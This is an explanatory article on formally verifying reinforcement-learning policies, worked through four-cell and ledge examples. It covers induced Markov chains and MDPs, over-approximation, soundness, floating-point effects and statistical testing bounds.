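# Over-approximation of reachable behaviour in verifying the safety of probabilistic and learned policies

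## Policies, reachable states and safety requirements

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. Engineers train policies to steer robots, play video games and tune the antennas of mobile networks. Most of these policies are neural networks, and nobody can tell by reading a network's weights whether it will drive a robot into a wall. Verification is the attempt to prove by computation that it will not, using a mathematical model of the policy and its surroundings. Computing everything the policy and its surroundings can do together exactly is often infeasible, so many verifiers analyse an over-approximation, which is a set or model that contains every real behaviour and possibly others.

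Such a proof is only as good as its definitions of "behaviour" and "unsafe". A world of four cells is enough to explain both.

### A world of four cells

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain their method using an agent that moves among four cells, A, B, C and D, starting in A. The state is the cell the agent occupies, and its actions are UP, DOWN and NOP ("no operation"). The environment is everything that determines, partly by chance, which state follows an action. For example, UP in A leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. For the remaining rules, suppose that DOWN in A and NOP in any cell leave the agent where it is, that UP in C leads to D, and that B is unsafe because it contains a pit.

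A model of this form is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, including an initial state, and a set of actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state, but it does not specify which action the agent takes. An MDP assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy chooses which action to take in each state of the MDP. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, for example DOWN in A. A stochastic policy draws its action from a distribution that depends on the state. Gross and Spieker's policy takes UP in A with probability 0.3 and DOWN with probability 0.7. Its support in A is the set of actions with nonzero probability, which are UP and DOWN. Suppose that it always takes NOP in C.

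Randomness in a policy can be useful, even in a safety-critical system. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention adversarial environments, where an opponent could exploit a predictable agent, and settings where the agent sees only part of the state. Random choice also keeps an agent exploring while it learns.

All the policies so far are memoryless, meaning that the current state alone determines the action or its distribution. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general definition, in which the choice can depend on the whole history of states and actions. Gross and Spieker's method does not cover policies with memory.

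### From policy to Markov chain

Put a policy into an MDP and no choices remain. What is left is the induced Markov chain, a model with a single distribution over next states for each state. Write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes a in s. The chain then moves from s to s′ with probability

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · T(s, a, s′).

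The sum runs over all actions because several of them may lead to the same state. Only UP leads from A to B, so that transition has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Similarly, the agent moves from A to C with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and it stays in A with the remaining probability of 0.70.

Gross and Spieker's software builds the chain outward from the initial state. It queries the policy for its action probabilities in each new state, adds the successors of every action in the support, and repeats this until it finds no new states. The intermediate model, which leaves the choice among the supported actions open, is the induced MDP. The method treats the network as a black box, so the network's size does not matter, although each additional state requires another query.

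A run, or path, is a sequence of states that starts in the initial state and in which each state follows its predecessor with positive probability. For example, A, A, C, C, C and so on is a run of the four-cell chain. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) defines a state as reachable if some path visits it. In this chain, A, B and C are reachable. The MDP allows a move from C to D, but this policy never makes it, so D is not reachable under this policy. Reachability depends on both the policy and the environment.

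The horizon is the number of steps over which safety must hold. It can be finite, as in "no collision within 30 steps", or infinite.

### How a neural network outputs probabilities

A policy network takes the state as a list of numbers and computes one score for each action. Choosing the action with the highest score gives a deterministic policy. If that action is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC, the tool Gross uses, replaces it with the first available action in alphabetical order. The policy under verification is then the network together with this rule.

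For a stochastic policy the usual recipe is the softmax function. With scores z₁, …, zₖ, action i receives probability

softmaxᵢ(z) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

Suppose the network's scores in A are 1.85 for DOWN, 1.0 for UP and −8 for NOP. The exponentials are about 6.36, 2.72 and 0.0003, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.70, 0.30 and 0.00004. NOP is very unlikely but still possible. Softmax gives every action a positive probability whatever the scores, because the exponential of a real number is always greater than zero. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) describes this as a limitation and proposes a replacement, sparsemax, that often returns exact zeros. Another common remedy is to set probabilities below some threshold to zero.

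*Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (2021) points out that lowering the "temperature", a number that divides the scores before softmax is applied, makes the distribution more peaked but never sparse, so every action keeps a nonzero probability. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of UP in the example drops from 0.30 to about 0.0002.

The softmax formula never gives exactly zero, but the program running on the robot can, because computers round numbers. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) warns that evaluating softmax is prone to underflow, the rounding of a tiny number to zero, especially at low precision. In the common 32-bit format, an action whose score is more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero. The NOP action in Gross and Spieker's example has a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax layer in exact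 arithmetic could not produce.

### "Never" and "at most p"

Calling a policy safe can mean that it never reaches an unsafe state, or that its failure probability, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon, is at most some number p. In a finite Markov chain, the first requirement is equivalent to a failure probability of zero. If an unsafe state is reachable, some finite run leads to it, and the probability of that run is positive because it is a finite product of positive probabilities. The second requirement is weaker than the first when p is above zero.

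Both requirements concern whole runs, but a good deal of work on neural networks checks only individual decisions, such as whether the policy ever chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification. Such checks need no model of the environment and scale much better. But a policy can pass them at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors compound over a long run.

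A model checker is a program that determines whether a model satisfies a formal requirement. It treats the two requirements differently.

To check a "never" requirement, a model checker only needs to search the reachable states. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, normally begins by computing all states reachable from the initial ones. If an unsafe state is among them, the requirement fails, and the run that leads there is a counterexample. In the notation of PRISM's *Non-probabilistic Properties* manual page, the query E [ F "unsafe" ] is true if some path eventually reaches an unsafe state, however unlikely that path is. In the four-cell world, the search finds the pit after one step, and it would do so even if the policy took UP one time in a billion.

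For "at most p", the checker has to calculate. PRISM's *The P operator* page describes queries that compare the probability of a set of paths with a bound, so that P<=0.01 [ F "unsafe" ] demands a failure probability of at most 1%. With a finite horizon of k steps, Bacci and Parker compute the probability by a recursion. It is 1 in an unsafe state. In a safe state with no steps left it is 0. Everywhere else it is the average of the successors' values with one step fewer to go, weighted by the transition probabilities. Writing xₖ for the failure probability from A within k steps, the four-cell chain gives

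xₖ = 0.06 · 1 + 0.24 · 0 + 0.70 · xₖ₋₁, with x₀ = 0.

The failure probability is 0.06 over one step, 0.102 over two and about 0.131 over three. With no limit on the number of steps, it solves x = 0.06 + 0.70x, which gives 0.2. The same policy therefore satisfies "at most 0.1" over one step but violates it over two, so a failure probability means little unless the number of steps is stated.

Real models produce the same kind of equations, but many more of them. The model checker Storm solves them numerically, by default to a precision of 10⁻⁶. Volk and colleagues computed the maximum probability of winning a children's board game as 0.6314, but with the precision loosened to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815. Underestimating a failure probability in this way would make a policy look safer than it is.

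Gross and Spieker applied this procedure to trained policies. In a simplified version of the video game Freeway, in which a chicken tries to cross a busy road, the induced chain had 496 states, and Storm computed a probability of 0.7 that the chicken gets across. This value is enough to check any threshold on that probability, so the policy satisfies "at least 0.6" and violates "at least 0.9". In a grid with two moving obstacles, the policy collided within the 100-step horizon with probability 0.84. Computing this took about 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the model, which had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions. When positions and speeds are real numbers, as in the systems that Bacci and Parker study, there are infinitely many states, so they cannot all be enumerated.

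### What test runs can support

A policy can be tested by running it many times. This requires neither access to the network's weights nor a formal model of the environment, and sometimes it is the only option. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, consider a buyer who receives a policy from a vendor as a sealed program. They treat each test episode as an independent trial, calculate an upper confidence bound on the failure probability from the number of failures, and accept the policy only if the bound is no higher than the failure probability the buyer will tolerate.

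The best possible outcome of such a test is that no run fails. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n runs without a failure, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest p not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors have long used this rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero.

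Under the exact formula, which *R-BED* (2026) tabulates, it takes 29 clean runs to bring the bound below 0.1, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. Each further tenfold reduction in the bound requires about ten times as many runs. A target of one failure in a billion would therefore take about three billion clean runs, and no number of clean runs can establish that a failure will never occur.

A clean test record is also weak evidence when failures are rare, because a system that sometimes fails would probably still produce one. Kaur (2026) calculates this for safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and the same arithmetic applies to policies. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 59% chance of passing 520 trials without a failure. One that fails once in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000.

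The 3/n bound depends on assumptions that are easy to violate. Correlated test runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs, which is why GS and colleagues draw a fresh starting state and fresh noise for each episode. The bound also holds only for the conditions from which the tester drew the runs. Kaur notes that, without some assumption linking the test to deployment, a test with no failures places no upper bound on the failure rate in use. Similarly, a model checker's verdict holds for the MDP, and the real road may behave differently.

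Proof can reduce the set of inputs that need to be sampled. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a program that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of the inputs it receives in use. If tests are chosen at random, 175 out of 176 cannot reveal a failure. The paper's tool, DiSE, first proves that no input below 50 causes a failure, then samples only from the rest, where each test is 176 times as informative.

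## What a proof about a larger set of behaviours establishes

When a policy and its environment have too many states to enumerate, a verifier can still prove safety by analysing a larger set of behaviours, an over-approximation. The argument is short:

1. Every real behaviour is in the larger set.
2. Nothing in the larger set is unsafe.
3. So no real behaviour is unsafe.

Let R be the set of states the real system can reach, R̂ the larger set, and U the set of unsafe states. If R̂ contains every state in R (R ⊆ R̂) and no unsafe states (R̂ ∩ U = ∅), then the real system cannot reach an unsafe state (R ∩ U = ∅). The first condition can be called containment. The hard part is ensuring containment while keeping R̂ simple enough for a computer to check the second condition.

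Suppose the pit in the four-cell world is in a fifth cell, E, which no action can reach from the other four. The agent then stays within {A, B, C, D} whatever the policy does. That set contains all the states this policy reaches, {A, B, C}, and does not contain E, so the policy is safe. The verifier has shown this without querying the network.

If the pit is moved to D, the larger set contains an unsafe cell, but this policy never reaches it. An unsafe element of the larger set does not prove the policy unsafe, because the over-approximation may have added that element. Likewise, if D were the goal, its presence in the larger set would not show that this policy can reach it.

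Over-approximation comes from the analysis of ordinary computer programs. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) gave a general theory of replacing a program's exact meaning with a coarser description whose conclusions stay consistent with the exact one. Several known methods of program analysis are special cases of this theory. For example, an analyser can describe a variable's possible values by an interval, keeping only the minimum and maximum. If x can only be 1, 2 or 9, the analyser records [1, 9]. It can then prove that x is never 10, but it will raise a false alarm about a division by x − 5, because the interval contains 5.

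Even an exact set of reachable states loses information, because it allows jumps from one run to another, as Cousot points out in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) illustrate this with a pendulum at rest in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*. A single disturbance shifts the pendulum's angle by either a or −a, and the angle stays the same at the next step. The reachable angles are {−a, a} at both steps, so the sets together also allow the sequence a, −a, which the pendulum cannot produce. This does not affect a check that the angle never exceeds 2a, but a verifier checking that the pendulum never swings from a to −a in one step would raise a false alarm.

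### Safe, unsafe or undecided

Comparing the larger set with the unsafe region has three possible outcomes. If the two are disjoint, the system is safe. If the larger set lies wholly inside the unsafe region, the system is unsafe, because the set contains all of its real behaviour. If they overlap only partly, the comparison doesn't establish whether the system is safe.

Suppose a verifier checks whether a policy ever chooses "forward" for some range of sensor readings with an obstacle directly ahead. Let d be the score of "forward" minus the highest score of any other action, so that the policy drives forward when d is positive. If the verifier proves that d lies between −3 and −1, the policy never drives forward on these readings. If it proves that d lies between 0.5 and 2, the policy drives forward on all of them. Bounds of −1 and 2 leave the question open, because the real values might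 run from −0.8 to −0.2, or they might go up to 1.5.

To prove a policy unsafe from an over-approximation of its runs, a verifier has to check each time step separately. The set of all states reachable during a run includes the initial state, so it can lie entirely inside the unsafe region only if the agent starts there. But if every state in the over-approximation at step 10 is a collision, the policy has certainly crashed by step 10.

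The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines reachability-based verification only for the "unsafe" verdict, under which a policy violates the requirement if and only if the over-approximated output set lies inside the unsafe region. That condition is sufficient for a violation but not necessary. A policy that drives into the obstacle on half of the readings would not count as violating the requirement, because some of its outputs are safe. Under the survey's other definition, which is based on searching for a violation, a single violating input is enough. The survey also acknowledges that bounds may be too coarse to certify or refute a property, which leaves the result undecided.

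An undecided verdict is not evidence for or against safety. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network whose output must never fall below −2.5. The verifier's first alarm is false because the input it reports meets the requirement. But after splitting the problem into smaller ones, the verifier finds an input that violates the requirement.

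### Sound and complete

Testing examines only a subset of what the system can do, which is called an under-approximation. A failure in testing proves the system unsafe, but the absence of failures does not prove it safe. A targeted search for failures has the same limitation. So does checking only the first k steps when the requirement has no time limit, since, as Cousot notes, this can miss later errors.

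Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, consider verifiers that answer "true", "false" or "unknown" when asked whether a property holds. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. A program can easily be sound by always answering "unknown", or complete by always answering "true". A search for failures that answers "true" when it finds none is complete but unsound. Over-approximation is sound as long as the larger set contains every reachable behaviour, but it is usually incomplete, because the extra behaviours sometimes prevent the verifier from recognising a safe system.

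No automatic method can be both sound and complete for programs in general, because verifying them is undecidable. Many neural networks are easier to verify because they are built from ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero. A verifier can treat the negative and positive cases separately and solve each exactly. Marabou, a tool that does this, is sound and complete for such networks in real-number arithmetic. But the problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the running time of these tools grows exponentially with the size of the network. For these networks, over-approximation saves time but leaves some verdicts undecided.

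Soundness depends on the verifier's assumptions about the system. If one of them is false, the real system may do something outside the larger set, and a correct proof about that set does not cover that behaviour.

### When the environment model leaves something out

*Case Study* (2019) reports tests of neural controllers for an autonomous racing car in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the one in the verification model. The car navigated by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. About 10% of runs were unsafe even with most reflective surfaces covered, and there were more crashes with the surfaces uncovered. Reflections made some laser readings fail, which the LiDAR model did not allow for, so the car received inputs outside the larger set.

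When two models disagree, either could be wrong. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), researchers used a theorem prover for physical systems to examine two networks that had driven flawlessly in simulation, and found concrete counterexamples for both in the formal model. They mostly blamed the simulator, but acknowledged that the formal model could be at fault in other cases. A model that allows behaviour that can't really happen causes false alarms, while one that leaves out real behaviour can make an unsafe system look safe.

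One remedy is to widen the model until it covers the real system's observed behaviour. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) does this by measuring the gap between simulator and hardware, adding it to the model as uncertainty and verifying the enlarged model. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Lützow, Urbano and colleagues apply a related method to car brakes on a test bench. They add a bounded disturbance to a model that predicts a single most likely course of events. They then use optimisation to search for a disturbance set that makes the predicted sets as small as possible while still containing every measured output at every step.

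Measurements are a sample of the system's behaviour, so they can show only that the model will probably cover the next behaviour. A proof built on such a model has the same limits as a record of passed tests, but it is still useful because the verifier can examine far more combinations of disturbances than anyone could test physically.

### Memory and partial observation

The induced Markov chain has one action distribution per state, but a policy with memory may have several for the same state. Suppose the agent in the four-cell world takes NOP in C for ten steps and then takes UP. A verifier that queries the policy once in C, with its memory in its initial state, records only NOP and reports that D is unreachable, even though the agent moves to D on the eleventh step.

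The exact solution includes the memory in the state, so that "in C for the third step" and "in C for the tenth step" are different states. This can greatly increase the number of states. A coarser solution allows, in each cell, every action that the policy could take there under at least one possible content of its memory. This is a valid over-approximation, but it also allows the agent to leave C immediately.

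A policy that sees only part of the state still has a single action distribution for each state, provided it has no memory and its observation depends only on the current state. Noisy sensors remove this guarantee, because the same state can produce different readings and hence different actions. Marzari and colleagues describe the usual answer, which is to verify the policy for a neighbourhood of inputs around the nominal reading, chosen to cover sensor noise and errors in estimating the state. Containment then depends on whether the neighbourhood is large enough to include the actual readings. A range of a few centimetres around each LiDAR reading would not have covered the readings from the racing car's failed beams.

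### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs about neural networks treat weights and scores as real numbers. Deployed networks usually compute in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, and round after almost every operation. For a deterministic policy, rounding matters most when two actions have nearly equal scores, because it can reverse their order and make the agent take an action that the proof ruled out.

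Rounding can also invalidate mathematical facts on which a proof relies. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. The order of operations can also change a result. In the 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, while the same sum rearranged as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

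Szász and colleagues use that sum to separate two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output of the real-number network. A practically sound one bounds everything the deployed network may output, including the different results parallel hardware can produce for the same input by adding numbers in a different order. They tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on networks designed to expose the difference, and none was practically sound. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not have helped, because the deployed network would still round. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) had already reported concrete failures of this kind in two verifiers.

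The danger of false certificates seems to be small for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studied a certifier for image classifiers that computes in exact arithmetic and has been formally proved correct. It certifies an image if no change of size ε or less can alter the classification. Murray found false certificates only for values of ε up to about two millionths. At the standard values, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found none among the certified test images. Murray then altered the weights of a digit classifier in a way that barely changed its behaviour in real arithmetic. The certifier still certified 9,549 test images, but for 24 of them the search found a nearby image that the deployed network, run in floating point, classified differently. In a similarly altered network for CIFAR-10,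 a set of small colour photographs, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

Widening the set works here too. The original certifier approves an image if m > L · ε for every competing class. Here m is the lead of the winning class's score over the competitor's, and L limits how fast that lead can shrink as the image changes. Murray adds a bound E on the effect of rounding, so the condition becomes

m > L · ε + E.

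With L = 5, ε = 0.3 and E = 0.1, for example, the lead must exceed 1.6 instead of 1.5. On the digit classifier, the share of certified images fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. Measurements from a more precise run of the network tightened the bound and raised the share to 32.95%. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing, which is a problem because specialised hardware is often designed for such short formats.

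Another option is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 verification problems in C, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and ran eight software verifiers that support floating-point arithmetic on them. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and the rest were inconclusive. Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms. The other ten, all from the tool PeSCo, classified an unsafe program as safe. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2024 version of ESBMC, the most successful of the tools that made no mistakes, solved 162 problems. The 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

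*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) discusses quantised networks, which avoid floating point by computing with integers, so the order of additions no longer affects the result. These networks need different verification methods from those designed for real numbers. Gross and Spieker's method largely avoids the rounding problem by querying the running network, so the model already includes the rounding, provided that the deployed machine rounds in the same way.

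### When the policy is retrained

A proof about a network applies to one set of weights. Manino and colleagues state that they assume training has finished. Retraining changes the weights, and even repeating the same training run may not reproduce them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy between repetitions on different platforms. If a policy goes on learning after deployment, each update can take it further from the network the proof covers.

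Engineers of physical systems face the same problem whenever they replace a part or update the software. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recommend enlarging the model's uncertainty set by a cautious amount right after the change, then refitting it once new measurements are available. Engineers have to repeat the safety check on the enlarged model, but they don't have to build a new one.

Some proofs still hold after a policy is retrained. The set {A, B, C, D} covers every policy in the four-cell world, so the proof that the agent never reaches E holds for all of them. A proof about the induced MDP is less general but can still hold after an update. If it shows that no sequence of supported actions leads to an unsafe state, it also applies to any new memoryless policy that, in each state, takes only actions the old policy might have taken there, however much their probabilities have changed.

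## Treating every action of nonzero probability as possible

The simplest way to over-approximate a stochastic policy is to drop the probabilities of its actions and keep only the list of actions it might take in each state. The resulting model, the induced MDP, shows exactly whether the policy can ever reach an unsafe state, but its bound on the probability of reaching one can be useless.

### From support to induced MDP

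In symbols, the support of a policy π in a state s is

τ(s) = {a : π(a|s) > 0}.

The function τ is a permissive policy, which gives a set of allowed actions for each state. An ordinary policy complies with τ if it takes only allowed actions, whatever their probabilities. Every policy complies with its own support, so anything that holds for all compliant policies also holds for the policy under verification.

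Permissive policies come from controller design. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) compute sets of acceptable actions so that a controller can cope if one becomes unavailable at runtime. In their example, a robot has to reach a location in at most five moves on average, although another robot may get in its way. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average and going east first takes 5, so the controller can allow both. A designer wants these sets to be as large as possible, provided that every compliant policy meets the requirement, whereas a verifier starts from a finished policy and wants the smallest sets that contain its behaviour.

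Gross and Spieker build the induced MDP outward from the initial state and leave the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. In the four-cell world, the construction starts in A, where it keeps UP and DOWN and leaves out NOP. UP adds the states B and C, while DOWN leads back to A. In C the policy always takes NOP, which adds no new states, and B is the pit, where the run ends. The induced MDP has three states and a choice only in A. It keeps the environment's probabilities for UP, 0.2 and 0.8, but drops the policy's action probabilities in A, 0.3 and 0.7.

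A verifier can also use a permissive policy when the deployed agent will have less information than it had in training. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a taxi whose fuel gauge cannot distinguish between levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, the permissive policy allows every action that the trained policy takes at any of them. If the trained policy drives north at level 8 and east at levels 9 and 10, the permissive policy allows both directions at all three. The model checker then computes best-case and worst-case probabilities, which are closer together when fewer levels look the same on the gauge.

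### Why the answer to "never" is exact

In a finite model, the induced MDP and the induced Markov chain have exactly the same reachable states. The proof has two parts.

Suppose the chain can move from s to s′. The probability of this move is the sum of π(a|s) · T(s, a, s′) over all actions a, so at least one term is positive. The action in that term is in the support of π(·|s) and can lead to s′, so the induced MDP allows the same move. Hence every run of the chain is also a run of the induced MDP.

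For the converse, take any finite path through the induced MDP that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ by the actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁. The real policy produces this path with probability

π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₀, a₀, s₁) · … · π(aₙ₋₁|sₙ₋₁) · T(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ).

Every factor is positive because each action is in the support and each transition is possible. A finite product of positive numbers is positive, so the chain also reaches sₙ with positive probability.

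A search of the induced MDP therefore finds an unsafe state exactly when the policy can reach one. The same holds for a finite horizon, because the path takes the same number of steps in both models. *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022) cites a related fact about MDPs in general: if some policy can stay safe with probability one, or with probability arbitrarily close to one, then some policy can stay safe on every run.

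A correct alarm can concern a failure too unlikely to matter in practice. In a model with N states, the shortest path to an unsafe state takes at most N − 1 steps, since it never visits a state twice. If every possible transition has probability at least m, the failure probability is at least m^(N−1). For 11 states and m = 0.001, this lower bound is only 10⁻³⁰.

The proof also assumes that the verifier correctly identifies which actions have nonzero probability under the policy. If the deployed program rounds tiny softmax probabilities to zero, an induced MDP built from the exact formula may contain states that the running policy can't reach.

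### A robot on a ledge

Suppose a robot has to walk along a ledge for 100 steps. In each step it can take FORWARD, which keeps it on the ledge, or OFF, which makes it fall. Its policy takes OFF with probability 0.001. The probability of surviving all 100 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the exact failure probability is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

The induced MDP has the same two actions on the ledge but no probabilities for them, so it has no single failure probability. A model checker instead computes the highest and lowest values that any choice of actions can produce. In the notation of Volk and colleagues, a Pmax query asks for the maximum over all policies. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the maximum and minimum for a horizon of h steps in the same way. To calculate the maximum, the checker uses the recursion for Markov chains but takes the worst allowed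 action instead of averaging over actions:

xₖ(s) = max over a in τ(s) of Σ T(s, a, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and xₖ(s) is the maximum failure probability from s within k steps.

On the ledge, the worst action is OFF, so the maximum failure probability is 1. The minimum is 0, from taking FORWARD 100 times. These bounds from the induced MDP are too wide to prove that the policy meets a requirement of "at most 0.1", even though it does.

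A better analysis of the same model wouldn't tighten the upper bound. Every policy that takes OFF with probability p strictly between 0 and 1 has the same induced MDP, but its failure probability, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, depending on p. At p = 10⁻⁹, the robot falls about once in ten million walks, and the upper bound is still 1.

The bound becomes less conservative as the walk gets longer. Over 1,000 steps, the exact failure probability is about 0.63, and over 10,000 it is about 0.99995. With no limit on the number of steps, the robot falls with probability 1, and the bound is exact.

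### When the bound is useful

In the four-cell world, the induced MDP gives a much better bound. The worst action in A is UP, which leads to the pit with probability 0.2 and otherwise to C, where the agent stays. The maximum probability of reaching the pit is therefore 0.2 for every horizon, while the exact value rises from 0.06 over one step to 0.2 with no limit on the number of steps. This bound proves that the probability is at most 0.25 for this policy and every other policy with the same support.

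The difference is that the agent can take UP only once. Suppose the ledge has a railing that catches the robot nine times out of ten and sets it back on the path. The exact failure probability over 100 steps falls to about 0.01. But in the model checker's worst case, the robot tries to jump at every step, and the maximum failure probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99997. Randomness in the environment keeps the bound low only if the agent cannot repeat the risky action many times.

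Leaving the choice open also loses little precision when the agent's choices hardly affect the outcome. In the children's board game that Volk and colleagues model, most of what happens depends on the roll of a die. They found that the expected length of a game is between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds, whatever strategy the players use.

An induced MDP that covers several policies at once can also cause false alarms because it allows combinations of choices that no single policy makes. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two decisions and a requirement that the failure probability be at most 0.3. Choosing action a in one state and action c in the other gives a failure probability of 0.36, while the other three combinations satisfy the requirement. But a permissive policy that contains those three safe policies must allow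 both a and c, so it also allows the unsafe combination. Listing the forbidden combinations would avoid this, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

A verifier can tighten the bound by keeping some information about the probabilities. Junges and colleagues allow a permissive policy to specify a set of distributions for each state. If each set contains just one distribution, the result is the induced Markov chain. Dräger and colleagues instead draw the set of allowed actions at random. In their example, a robot is allowed to go either east or south with probability 0.5, only south with probability 0.3 and only east with probability 0.2. However it chooses when both are allowed, it goes south with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. Interval MDPs also keep a lower and an upper bound on each probability.

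### Goals that the policy reaches eventually

The exactness proof covers unsafe states because a finite path is enough to reach one. It does not extend to a requirement that the agent eventually reach a goal, because only an infinite run can violate that requirement.

Suppose a robot is circling in a loop, and at each step its policy leaves the loop for the charging station with probability 0.5. The probability that it is still circling is about 0.001 after ten steps and tends to zero, so the robot reaches the charger with probability 1, or "almost surely". But the induced MDP allows it to stay in the loop at every step, so the minimum probability of reaching the charger is 0, and a verifier that relies on this minimum raises a false alarm.

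The induced MDP still contains enough information for the right answer, because whether a finite Markov chain reaches a goal with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible. The chain does so exactly when the goal remains reachable from every state it can visit before reaching the goal. *Interactive verification of Markov chains* (2012) includes a machine-checked proof that a condition of this kind is sufficient. If the condition holds in a chain with N states, there is some α > 0 such that the chain reaches the goal within N steps with probability at least α from any state it can visit before the goal. The probability of not reaching the goal within mN steps is then at most (1 − α)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows.

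The verifier should therefore search the induced MDP for a reachable state from which no path leads to the goal, rather than minimise over all policies. The loop has no such state, so the robot reaches the charger with probability 1.

This test can fail when there are infinitely many states. For example, an agent on an endless line might move one step away from its goal with probability 2/3 and one step closer with probability 1/3. The goal is always reachable, but an agent that starts one step away gets there with probability only 1/2. *Decisive Markov Chains* (2007) identifies classes of infinite chains in which this cannot happen, such as those that almost surely return to some finite set of states.

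Assuming fairness also rules out the endless loop. In a fair run, the agent does not keep returning to the same state while forever ignoring a possible action. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) proves that, for policies with finite memory, all fair runs reach a target if and only if the target is reached with probability 1. The equivalence fails for some more complex requirements about the order of events.

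*Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) objects that fairness amounts to assuming that anything one tries often enough will eventually succeed, which is often unwarranted. This assumption is unnecessary for a fixed stochastic policy in a finite model, because the constant probabilities imply success with probability 1. A policy that keeps learning may not succeed with probability 1. If the probability of leaving the loop is 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, the robot has about a 29% chance of circling forever, even though it could leave at any step.

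A policy that reaches the goal almost surely may also take too long to do so. The robot leaves the loop within three steps with probability 0.875, and a verifier can't calculate this probability from the support alone.

### Which bound to use

The maximum probability is a cautious bound for a failure, but for a desirable event the verifier needs the minimum. The maximum is then the probability under the best allowed choices, and the real policy may do much worse.

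| Requirement | Proved if | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability at most p | maximum ≤ p | minimum > p |
| Success probability at least q | minimum ≥ q | maximum < q |

If neither condition holds, the result is undecided.

For the board game, Volk and colleagues computed a strategy that maximises the probability of winning. Under this strategy, the probability of collecting all the cherries before the raven reaches the orchard is 0.77. The maximum over all strategies is 0.91, so using it would overstate this strategy's probability by 0.14.

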